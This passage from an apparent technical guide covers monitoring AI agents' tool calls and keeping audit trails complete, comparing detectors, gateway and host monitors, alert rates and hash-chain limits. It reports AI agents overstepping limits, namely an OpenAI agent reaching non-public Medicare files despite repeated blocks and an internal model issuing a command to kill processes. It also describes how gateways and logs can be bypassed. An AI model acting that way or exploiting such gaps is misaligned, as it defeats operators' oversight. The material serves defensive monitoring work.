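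| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Transition model | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The transition model caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged four of 34 safe runs. Because the test was so small, the model's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

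A more serious problem is that the kind of task alone predicts violations as well as the transition model does. Across all 357 runs, communication and data-handling tasks produced 180 of the 186 violations but only 20 of the 171 safe runs. An operator who flagged every such task, without looking at the agent's actions, would detect 97% of violations with 12% false alarms. The model may have learned little beyond the kind of task. At the thresholds that Dhodapkar and Pishori favor, 0.4 to 0.5, a data-handling task is above the threshold at every level short of a violation, while a programming task never reaches it.

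The comparison also understates what the keyword monitor can detect. The monitor flags every use of a network tool, and a violation requires network use, so it should have flagged nearly every violation by the time it occurred. Its score is apparently low because those flags came too late to count as warnings. A gateway that checks calls before they run could still have acted on them, but it would also have interrupted more than half of the safe runs.

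The labels also favor the transition model. They come from much the same rules as the monitor's levels, and those rules don't depend on an email's content. An agent that removes every private detail before sending a summary is still labeled a violator, which may help explain why all 100 communication runs were labeled violations. If a judge correctly approved such an email, the experiment would record a miss.

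Finally, nobody was attacking these agents, and repeated runs of the same task probably ended up in both the training and test data. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast and workable, but it is weak evidence that the model would detect an attacker or work on new tasks. An operator who tries such a model should first check that it beats the crude rule of flagging whole categories of task.

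### Gateway, host or trajectory

Engineers disagree about where such monitoring belongs. Some favor the gateway because all tool calls are meant to pass through it before taking effect. Surapani and colleagues argue that security depends on this moment, when a system can check the user's authority, the operator's policy and the call's exact arguments together. They draw on the old security principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access at the time of use instead of trusting a credential issued at the start.

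How well this works depends on the classifier. In Ray's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, with 9% false blocks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injections, it flagged 54% of the injections, with 10% false blocks.

The gap is less certain than it looks because the AgentDojo set had only 35 injections, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The injections were also bare instructions rather than tool calls, and were tested without the surrounding conversation. Still, the result makes sense, because Llama Guard checks for harmful content and a request to send money to a particular account doesn't contain any.

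Such a request is harmful because of who made it, so recording the source helps, but only if the judge can use it. In another experiment, Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that receives only the call can't do better than chance on these pairs. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the two versions equally in the rest.

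Ray also put gates in front of a working agent. One gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the agent's task completion fell from 25% to 18%. With a less strict gate, which blocked 12% of calls, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate run of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the stricter gate was on, because a blocked agent tries something else. An operator therefore can't predict a gate's effect just by scoring old logs.

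One argument for monitoring the tool or the host computer is that an agent's actions take effect there. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user whose actions the operating system has to mediate, in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They examined four popular open-source agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to defeat the checks too.

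A monitor outside the agent can record which files changed and what data left, even if a call bypassed the gateway. Comparing its records with the gateway's would reveal the bypass. However, one call to run a test suite can produce thousands of file and process events, with nothing to show which customer's request caused them. Pirch and colleagues tested protections, not alarms, so their results don't show how many attacks a host monitor would detect.

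Neither place is enough if the monitor judges one action at a time. In the attack that Microsoft analysed, every action looked legitimate on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports the same difficulty with an internal model that can work unsupervised for very long periods. Individual steps looked acceptable, but together they led to results that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

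OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way on replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop, which looks harmless only because it timed out before it ran.

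Trajectory monitoring can miss harm that builds up across sessions. An agent might read 20 customer records in each of 50 sessions, and no single session would look unusual. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on accumulated harm as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Counters like Ray's solve the problem for harm that can be measured by a running total, if the operator counts by customer, recipient or agent as well as by session, but they can't detect when a series of harmless facts together reveals a secret.

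Apparently no published test runs the same attacks against all three kinds of monitor. The gateway is the natural place to start because it can stop calls before they take effect and store the history that trajectory checks need. An independent limit on files and network connections then covers calls that bypass the gateway. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI recommends that developers combine the two by checking each proposed call against the approved scope and enforcing file and network boundaries separately. A model that reads whole trajectories costs more, so it makes most sense for agents that run for hours or can do serious damage.

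### One bad session in 10,000

Any of these detectors will struggle if bad sessions are rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 90% of bad sessions with false alarms on 15% of good ones. These rates are close to SafetyDrift's. In 10,000 sessions, the operator should expect

true alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
false alerts: 9,999 × 0.15 ≈ 1,500

That is about 1,700 false alerts for each true one. At 60,000 sessions a day, our shop would get about 9,000 false alerts and five or six true ones. If each took three minutes to read, reviewers would need 450 hours a day.

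The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for one alert in ten to be true. An operator would need to run a monitor on about 3,700 safe sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it is that good, and SafetyDrift's test had 34 safe sessions.

Published scores can hide this problem. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a reported F1 score above 0.94 for TraceAegis, which checks an agent's actions against learned templates. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct, and the second share depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test sessions were attacks, a detector with 94% detection and 6% false alarms would score 0.94. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same detector would produce about 640 false alerts for each true one.

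Detectors also differ in what the operator must provide. TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. MindGuard looks for tools with malicious descriptions and has an average precision of 94–99%, but it needs access to the model's internal values, as does the activation monitor for stolen credentials.

### Combining signals and sorting alerts

Requiring two signals at once removes most false alerts. Suppose a new destination appears in half of bad sessions and in 0.5% of good ones, independently of the monitor above. If the gateway alerts only when both signals are present, then in 10,000 sessions it produces

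true alerts: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
false alerts: 9,999 × 0.15 × 0.005 ≈ 7.5

That is about 17 false alerts for each true one, down from 1,700, but the gateway now misses 55% of bad sessions, up from 10%.

Signals are rarely independent, though. A new supplier can innocently cause a new destination, an unusual email and perhaps a few failed calls. If the monitor flags half of the good sessions with new destinations, instead of 15%, the number of false alerts per true one rises to 56. Combining signals works best when they have different innocent causes. A surprising sequence and a new destination often both result from new business, but a new destination and an instruction that came from an email attachment are less likely to share an innocent cause.

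Some events, such as a call to a decoy tool or an attempt to exceed a payment cap, warrant an alert on their own. For the rest, software can do much of the sorting before a person reads anything. It can check whether the user named the recipient, whether the address belongs to a known supplier, and whether a release that day introduced the tool. It can also group alerts with the same cause, so that a changed tool format produces one ticket instead of 600.

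Reviewers should then start with the calls that could do the most damage. They can leave an unusual search until morning, but an unusual payment or external email should not go out until someone approves it, since a ten-minute delay usually does little harm and nobody can recall the email later.

OpenAI's monitor sends alerts to the session's user for review, since the user knows what the agent was supposed to do and can quickly dismiss a false alarm. This suits a company whose users are its own staff. At our shop the user may be the attacker, so an employee has to review the alerts. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Starting cautiously is sensible if only a few people use the agent, but with 60,000 sessions a day, it is better to run a new monitor in shadow mode until its false-alarm rate is known.

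### How long detection takes

A detector that works only in retrospect can still find incidents, but late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending for an internal test gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to the early hours of 19 June, local time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible government agency, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating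 the facts". The agency checked the mailbox once a day and noticed the email about a day and a half after OpenAI sent it. It took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the access.

Monitoring at the host apparently did no better than monitoring by OpenAI, since the agency learned of the access from the email. Relying on monitoring where an agent's actions take effect is weak in this way because the system there may belong to somebody who isn't expecting an agent.

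The features listed earlier might have shortened the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent had met repeated blocks, which a counter of denied requests could have recorded. Repeated blocks alone would trigger far too many alerts. If one research run in 1,000 meets several refusals from the same site, a billion runs would produce a million alerts. According to OpenAI's email, the agent also created a small file on the agency's server. Research tasks rarely need to write to an outside server, so a rule that required both events would produce far fewer alerts.

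Operators should measure the time from the call to the alert, from the alert to a confirmed finding, and from the finding to the first message to whoever was affected. Better detectors shorten only the first interval. Retrospective searches also require old records. A gateway that deleted its tool-call logs after 30 days would have had none left from 19 June by August, when OpenAI's team documented the incident.

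## Finding missing records in an audit trail

Some records are deliberately deleted from an audit trail (the stored record of requests, verdicts, tool calls and results) on a schedule, but others disappear without anyone noticing, and the block rate may not reveal the loss. If our gateway's log lost 30% of its records at random, the counts of blocked and allowed requests would fall in the same proportion, so the block rate would stay at 1.25%.

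### How records disappear

In September 2024 Microsoft lost several weeks of security logs belonging to some of its customers. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for one bug in the log collection service triggered another in the programs that upload log data. Some of these programs began to fail at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to keep restarting the programs or their servers. The incomplete logs included sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and some of the data is permanently lost.

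A Microsoft vice-president confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back the change. According to the customer notice quoted by Business Insider, the fault affected only the collection of log events and caused no downtime, so customers could not have noticed it through an outage.

Records can also go missing after a system has stored them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a case in which sign-in events remained on Microsoft's servers but did not all reach the security product that looks for suspicious ones. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) reports that a task delivering Microsoft 365 data to the company's monitoring service failed for more than two days. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that if a subscription lapses, audit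 records for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, stop arriving without any alert.

Full queues are a particular problem for a gateway. To avoid making customers wait for logging, the gateway usually puts records in an in-memory queue, and a collector forwards them to storage. If the queue holds 2,000 records and they arrive 50 a second faster than the collector takes them, the queue fills in 40 seconds and the gateway drops the records that don't fit. Queues fill when traffic surges, so the gateway tends to lose records of an attack.

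Some records are missing because someone chose to discard them and later forgot. If our gateway keeps records of all 125 blocks in an hour but only a tenth of the 9,875 allowed requests, the block rate computed from the log will be about 11% instead of 1.25%. The log company DataSet advises customers with missing logs to search for discard rules that somebody turned on to save money, though its search doesn't show records discarded by the collector.

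Filtering by log level can also remove audit records. Solace's platform for running AI agents logs permission to use a tool at DEBUG and a refusal at WARN, and it passes audit records through the same filter as ordinary logs (*Managing Audit and Compliance*). An operator who keeps only INFO and above, a common setting, would presumably store every refusal and lose every permission. Other records are never created because the operator has not paid for them. Microsoft's enterprise subscription, for example, does not include audit logs for other companies' AI applications.

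Clock errors misplace records without deleting them. If a tool server's clock is two minutes fast, about 330 of every 10,000 hourly calls appear to belong to the next hour. An analyst who matches two logs hour by hour would then wrongly report hundreds of records as missing. A record can also arrive on time but lack its most important field. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a way to make Copilot use a file without the audit record naming it.

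### What one ledger lost under load

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how many records an audit trail loses when several processes write to it at once. The system under test checks each action that an agent proposes and writes everything to one ledger file. An action counts as fully covered if the ledger contains its verdict, its execution, a receipt and a closing entry. When actions ran one at a time, coverage was 100%. With simultaneous writers, records disappeared:

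| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

Another 12 lines were torn, containing only part of a record or a mix of several. The software that read the ledger skipped such lines silently, so an operator would learn of them only from a separate check that counts torn lines.

With the fix, a lock lets only one process write at a time, each record goes out in a single write, and the system waits until the record is on disk before continuing. Jing repeated the test five times at each level and found no lost records, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

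The ledger also became slower to search as it grew, and the system has to search it to confirm that an approval is genuine and unused. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that size, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards and stopping at the first match cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds.

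In runs of about 24 hours, latency rose almost exactly linearly with ledger size, by 50 milliseconds per 10,000 lines before the search fix and 25 after it. Part of the remaining delay came from the test software, which was reading the entire ledger to find the last record. After that was corrected, latency rose by only 4.6 milliseconds per 10,000 lines in a six-hour run.

One researcher ran these tests on one Windows computer, so a gateway that writes to a database or a log service could lose far fewer records, or none. Operators should still test their own ledgers with as many writers as they have in production, because one ledger scored perfectly in a sequential test but lost nearly a third of its records with eight concurrent writers.

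### The minimum record

To follow our customer's cancellation from message to outcome, an investigator needs four records:

| Record | Minimum content | Identifiers that join it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User, application, and a fingerprint of the text | Request ID, session ID |
| Verdict | Check, verdict, classifier version, policy version, and whether the check completed | Request ID, plus call ID if it concerns a tool call |
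| Tool call | Agent, tool, and a fingerprint of the arguments | Request ID, call ID, attempt number |
| Result | Success, failure or unknown, and a fingerprint of the result | Call ID, attempt number |

Every record also needs its own ID, a time, the name of the process that wrote it and a sequence number. The gateway should pass the call ID to the tool server, and the server should store it, because otherwise nobody can reliably match the gateway's log to the server's. Attempt numbers should be recorded too, because a repeated refund request may mean one payment or two.

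Published formats omit some of this. The key fields that Solace lists for a tool execution include the user, agent, tool and session, but no ID for the individual call. If an agent uses the same tool five times in a session, an investigator has to guess from the timestamps which permission belongs to which call. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document with no official standing), proposes a standard format with 11 mandatory fields, but the reference to the policy is optional. The minimum schema in AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* has no field for the policy. Leaving it out seems a mistake, given how much a refined policy improved the verdicts of Uber's judge.

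### Writing before the action or after it

Solace writes its tool-execution record after the tool returns, so that one entry can store both the outcome and the duration. But if the process crashes while the refund tool is running, the shop may have paid the customer without Solace recording the execution.

Writing the record before a tool call prevents a crash from leaving the call unlogged, but the log may then contain calls that never happened, because the process can also crash between the write and the call. For any action with consequences, it is best to write one record before the call and another after it. If the second record is missing, the outcome is unknown, and the operator can look up the call ID at the tool server.

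Timeouts need the same treatment. Suppose the gateway times out on a refund after 10 seconds, but the tool server completes it after 12. If the gateway records a failure and tries again, the customer may receive two refunds.

Sharif separates calls from responses, but requires an outcome on each record and has no "pending" value. In the draft's example, the call record already includes "success" and the time taken, which can't be known until the call finishes. An implementation that copied the example would lose the main benefit of having two records.

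Waiting for the disk before every action adds delay, as Jing's results show. An operator can require this wait only for calls that change something, such as refunds and outgoing emails, and let searches use the faster queue.

### Gap tests and their blind spots

Several tests can reveal missing records, and each has its own blind spot:

| Test | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | A missing record between two that arrived | Records lost at the end, and events that never received a number |
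| Heartbeats (regular "still running" records) | A process or collector that has stopped | Partial loss while heartbeats still arrive |
| Closing counts | A session with fewer records than its writer counted | Events that the writer never counted |
| Start and end pairs | A call without a result, or an orphan result without a call | Calls that have lost both records |
| Known test events | A type of event that the system doesn't record | Occasional losses, and routes without a test |
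| Reconciliation | Events in an outside log that the gateway's log lacks | Events missing from both |

Suppose a process numbers its records from 1 to 500 and crashes before sending the last 20. The log ends at 480 with no gap. In Solace's system, the replacement process starts again at 1 with a new random process ID, so an operator can't detect the loss from its numbers either. Including the latest sequence number in each heartbeat helps, because an operator who sees 500 in the last heartbeat knows that 20 records are missing.

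The gateway also has to assign the number before any filter or queue can discard the record. An event that it drops first and numbers never leaves no gap. Someone can also switch off Solace's audit logging with one setting. The platform continues to enforce permissions, and the only trace is a line in the ordinary log. (Hash chains, which link each record to the one before it, can't show an event that nobody wrote down either.)

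To help detect when the end of a session is missing, Sharif recommends that each session's last record state how many records the session contains. If that last record never arrives, monitoring software should mark the session as orphaned and add a substitute record. But a crash can then look much like a lost record, so someone has to find out which it was.

Sharif's example also shows how matching calls with responses can help. An agent checks a sanctions list and transfers £500. The sanctions check has both a call and a response, but the transfer has only a call. The closing count of six is correct, so only the pair test would reveal the transfer's missing response.

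Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) checked an audit log against known test events. The researchers created an agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, then changed its settings, published it and shared it. After 24 hours, they searched the log for each action and found that four types of event listed in Microsoft's documentation were missing. Anyone with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

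Microsoft fixed the fault, and all four types appeared when the researchers retested in October 2025. In November two were missing again, and by January one of those two appeared only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Operators should therefore repeat such tests. If a system records an event only half the time, one test has a 50% chance of revealing the fault and five have a 97% chance. But if the system loses only 1% of events, an operator needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Reconciliation is much better at finding small losses because it checks all the real traffic.

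### Comparing two logs

Suppose the gateway logs 9,700 tool calls in one day and the tool server logs 9,800. Matching them by call ID gives 9,600 calls that appear in both logs. The gateway's log is therefore missing 200 calls that the tool server recorded, and the tool server's log is missing 100 that the gateway recorded. Together the logs contain 9,900 different calls.

Some calls may be missing from both. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and the same method works here. The gateway's log contains 9,600 of the tool server's 9,800 calls, or 98.0%. If it is equally good at recording calls that the tool server missed, its 9,700 records are 98.0% of all calls:

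estimated calls = 9,700 × 9,800 / 9,600 ≈ 9,902

So about two calls are missing from both logs. The tool server's coverage is 9,600 / 9,700, or 99.0%.

This assumes that the two logs lose records independently, which often isn't true. Suppose both logs were complete for most of the day, and all the losses happened in one overloaded hour:

| | Rest of the day | Overloaded hour | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
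| Gateway records | 9,500 | 200 | 9,700 |
| Tool-server records | 9,500 | 300 | 9,800 |
| Matches | 9,500 | 100 | 9,600 |
| Estimated calls | 9,500 | 600 | 10,100 |
| Missing from both | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The daily totals are the same as before, but 200 calls, rather than two, are now missing from both logs. Calculating the estimate separately for each hour, tool and server reveals this, as long as losses are independent within each group.

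Grouping doesn't help if one fault deletes the same records from both logs. For example, both systems might save storage by keeping only call IDs that end in zero. Out of 10,000 calls, each log would then contain the same 1,000, and the formula would give 100% coverage even though 9,000 calls were missing. A failure in a shared collector has much the same effect. So does an agent that opens its own connection to an outside service, because the call passes through neither the gateway nor the tool server. If 500 calls bypassed both, the estimate would still be 9,902.

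The outside log should therefore use a different collector and storage system, and preferably belong to a different team or company. The model provider's usage report meets this standard and can reveal model calls that bypassed the gateway. But it usually gives only totals, which include retries and calls from anyone else using the same key, so the gateway should have its own key. Network logs can reveal connections to unexpected places, but they are a poor way to count calls because many calls can share one connection.

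The operator should first investigate the 200 calls that only the tool server recorded, since for each one, either the gateway's record was lost or the call never went through the gateway. Checking in the network logs whether the connection came from the gateway can help tell these cases apart. The 100 calls that only the gateway recorded may have failed on the way to the tool server. The operator should exclude calls that the gateway blocked, since they were never meant to reach the tool server.

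Matching errors also distort the result. If a software update removed the call ID from 50 of the matching records, matches would fall to 9,550 and the gateway's estimated coverage to 97.4%, even though the update deleted no records.

### Whether to stop when logging fails

If the gateway can't write to its log, it can stop traffic or continue without a record. A business such as our shop rarely has to choose, because it can store records on the gateway's own disk until the collector recovers. Sharif puts a record with optional fields at 800 to 2,000 bytes. At 10,000 requests an hour with six records each, the gateway would write at most 120 megabytes an hour, so ten gigabytes would last more than three days, enough to cover an interruption as long as WatchGuard's.

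The choice arises when the local disk also fails or fills up. I think the gateway should then stop processing refunds and cancellations, because otherwise an attacker who can flood the log can act without leaving a record. Stopping lets the same attacker interrupt refunds, but customers can wait an hour for one. The gateway can keep handling product questions, as long as it counts the requests it couldn't log and reports that number when the log recovers.

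Operators need to test this behaviour by breaking the log on purpose. Jing ran 32 cases with deliberate faults, including an unwritable ledger and a missing policy, and the system failed closed in 87.5% of them. At one point this figure dropped to 81.2% because a software change had stopped one of the simulated faults from taking effect, although the system had not become less safe. Operators should therefore confirm that the test stopped the log from working before drawing conclusions from the gateway's response.

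### How much content to keep

An audit trail can record every event without storing everything customers wrote. Sharif would ban raw inputs and outputs from the trail and instead store a hash of each, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Solace also excludes prompts, replies and tool arguments.

Storing only fingerprints of requests protects customers, but it makes the log much less useful after an incident, because an engineer can't read the blocked requests or run them through an earlier version of the classifier. Sharif proposes keeping any raw text in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record ID. This is a reasonable compromise, and it lets the operator delete the text much sooner than the records.

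Hashes of short or predictable text offer little privacy. If an argument is a six-digit order number, anyone with the log can hash all million possibilities and find the match almost instantly. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it also requires a secret, which is stored outside the log.

AWS recommends removing personal data before it reaches the log, so that it isn't exposed to everyone who reads the log. The redaction software must not change the identifiers used to join records, or every later comparison will show false gaps. When a customer asks for deletion, Sharif would replace the content with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's ID and time and gives the reason for the deletion. Without a tombstone, a lawful deletion would be hard to tell from a lost record.

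AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, while Sharif recommends keeping most audit trails for at least six months. After the Medicare incident, 30 days looks too short. For our shop, it would be sensible to keep the text for 90 days and the four minimum records for a year. We should reconcile the two logs every day, since this becomes impossible once either has expired.

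### A completeness alarm

A practical measure for tool calls is

completeness = tool-server calls with a full gateway trail / all tool-server calls

A complete audit trail contains the request, the verdict with its policy version, the tool call and the result. In the reconciliation example, completeness is at most 98.0%. If 150 of the 9,600 matching calls lack a policy version, it falls to 96.4%.

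The operator should wait about 15 minutes before counting incomplete trails, so that late records can arrive. Suppose 99.95% of calls normally have a complete trail, which means about five incomplete trails among 9,800 calls a day. An alarm set at three or more incomplete trails in an hour would go off by chance about once a month. If 200 records went missing evenly over a day, more than eight an hour, the alarm would almost certainly go off within the first hour. The operator should also check each refund that lacks a full trail, whatever the overall percentage.

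This ratio can't detect a fault that stops both logs. To catch such a fault, the gateway should also send a harmless test call, such as a search for a dummy order, along each route every few minutes and page an engineer if any of the call's records fails to reach storage. The ratio also leaves out requests that the gateway blocked before they reached a tool. To find missing records of those requests, the operator can compare the gateway's request records with the application's own count of messages.

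The share of missing records also limits how far every other rate can be trusted. If 200 of 10,000 request records are missing and 1.25% of the remaining 9,800 are blocks, the true block rate could be from about 1.2%, if none of the missing requests was blocked, to 3.2%, if all were.

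## Whether a log can prove that nothing is missing

An operator can find missing records by comparing the gateway's log with one kept by someone else. But an auditor or a customer in a dispute may receive only the gateway's log and cryptographic evidence that nobody has tampered with it. This evidence can show that the entries haven't changed since the gateway wrote them (integrity), but not that the gateway wrote an entry for every event (completeness), though people often assume it shows both.

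### Sealing five entries

Suppose our support agent handles one cancellation, and the gateway logs five events:

1. Read order 123.
2. Cancel order 123.
3. Refund $40.
4. Email the customer.
5. Close the ticket.

The gateway can sign each entry with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an intruder changes the refund in entry 3 to $400, the entry no longer matches its signature. But if the intruder deletes entry 3 or swaps it with entry 4, every remaining signature is still valid.

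A hash chain can reveal missing entries because each entry stores a hash of the one before. If entry 3 disappears, the hash stored in entry 4 doesn't match entry 2. Swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

The chain cannot reveal that the last entry, here entry 5, was deleted, because no entry follows it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports 2,000 trials, each of which deleted one randomly chosen record from a sealed log. The chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions and missed only those at the end. The percentage means little because it depends on the length of the logs. A random deletion hits the last entry 20% of the time in a log of five entries, and almost never in a log of 10,000. An intruder who wants to hide the latest event will delete the last entry, not a random one.

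A Merkle tree hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, called the root. With five entries, the software repeats the last one to fill the pairs. The root depends on every entry, so a stored root also exposes a change to entry 5. A customer who disputes her refund can verify entry 3 with the root and three other hashes, without seeing anyone else's data. In a log of 10,000 entries, she would need 14 other hashes.

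None of this stops somebody who holds the signing key, such as the operator, from rewriting the whole log and recalculating every hash. Guarding against that requires an outside checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash or root held by another party. The checkpoint also exposes an operator who shows two versions of the log to different auditors.

Here is what each method detects. The first four rows assume that the intruder doesn't recalculate any hashes:

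| What happens | Signatures | Hash chain | Merkle root stored with the log | Outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in entry 3 altered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry 3 deleted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entries 3 and 4 swapped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry 5 deleted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole log rewritten by someone with the key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Event never written | No | No | No | No |

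*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these methods in combination on a log of 10,000 simulated agent events. The chain alone missed changes to the final event. Adding Merkle roots made those changes detectable, but only outside checkpoints exposed a second version of the log.

They publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network with one checkpoint per 100 events. At our gateway's peak of 60,000 records an hour, that would cost about $33 a day, or almost $100,000 a day on Ethereum's main network. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed on a third party they trust. A shop could instead email its auditor one hash an hour, although it could still rewrite records made since the last email.

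### A sixth event

Suppose the agent also refunds $200 to a stranger just after the $40 refund, and the gateway never records it. The email to the customer is still entry 4 and stores the hash of entry 3. All five signatures are valid, and every link in the chain, the root and the checkpoint match. The auditor would see the same log if the $200 refund had never happened. Sequence numbers don't help, because the missing event never received one.

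Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Their system can detect that a whole batch of events is missing, but not that one event is missing from a batch. They suggest that special hardware could one day certify that the gateway is running a published, unmodified program, which would make bypassing it harder. They haven't built this, and they note that it would still leave some risk.

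Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar problem. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, the software company's chief technology officer, noticed on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, a user only had to ask for a summary without a link to the document to produce an empty log entry.

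A hash chain would not have exposed this fault, because it detects changes made after an entry is written, and this entry was empty from the start. Microsoft fixed the fault in August. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Korman went public because Microsoft said it wouldn't tell customers. Most of the details come from Korman, although Office 365 for IT Pros also reports the fix.

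Datadog Security Labs found a clearer example in Copilot Studio, where some administrative actions left no log entry at all. Microsoft rated the fault as important.

### Completeness by construction

An operator can try to make unrecorded actions impossible instead of looking for missing records afterwards. Tallam argues that ordinary logs have gaps because each program records only what its developers chose to record, and proposes a design that makes completeness "a property of the architecture, not of developer diligence". In this design, a single component decides on every action, and the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls carry out only what that component has approved. The component opens a record when it decides, and each control adds a signed report of what it did. If a control that the action depends on fails, the action doesn't go ahead.

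*Bounded Agents* (2026) is stricter about the order of events, because its system must store the record before the action can run. Applied to our shop, the argument would go like this:

1. The payment system makes a refund only if the request includes a valid one-time token.
2. Only the gateway can issue tokens, and it issues one only after storing a record of the refund.
3. Therefore, every refund has a record.

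This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. Even an attacker who controls the agent can't make it request a refund without leaving a record. The design also prevents unrecorded actions, whereas comparing two logs only reveals them later. And it covers actions that no outsider would record, such as a search of the shop's own database.

It does need several assumptions:

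- *There is no other route.* If the agent can find an old payment key or open its own network connection, the argument fails at the first step. Tallam's full design has seven points at which to check an agent, but concedes that only one of them, where a tool call leaves the agent, is available in all current software.
- *The recorder is trustworthy.* Tallam assumes that nobody has compromised the deciding component and says that a compromise would be catastrophic.
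- *The record comes first.* A gateway that queues its records and acts immediately can lose them in a crash. Tallam also lets operators run low-stakes actions before every control has reported back.
- *The record describes what happened.* If an agent runs a script that sends 50 emails, the gateway may have a perfect record of one command and none of the emails.
- *The store keeps what it receives.* This is where hash chains and outside checkpoints are useful.

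Tallam's tests don't show how often these assumptions hold. The agent and the controls were simulated, and the tests measured things like how fast decisions were made and whether someone with only some of the records could still narrow down what the agent had done. No test included an attempt to act without leaving a record. Tallam says that the design's guarantees are argued rather than formally proved, and that a complete system still has to be tested.

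### Why sealed records are not enough

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers the problem from an auditor's perspective. Suppose our shop claims that an employee approved every refund its agent made in March. An auditor can find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide. Zhao assumes that the team running the agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that outside parties, such as the payment provider, accurately record whatever passes through them.

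The proof compares two possible versions of March:

1. In the first version, the agent makes five refunds, all with approval, and logs all five. The claim is true.
2. In the second, the agent makes the same five refunds and a sixth without approval. The team leaves the sixth out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log contains the same five entries in both versions. The signatures, hashes and checkpoints depend only on those entries, so they are also the same.
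4. An auditor who reads only this material can't tell the two versions apart, so any fixed rule gives the same verdict for both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The auditor can safely say only that the records don't settle the claim.

The same reasoning applies to any log, however many valid entries it has, because someone could have left out one more violation. The auditor therefore needs a record that would differ if there had been a sixth refund, such as the payment provider's, which would list it.

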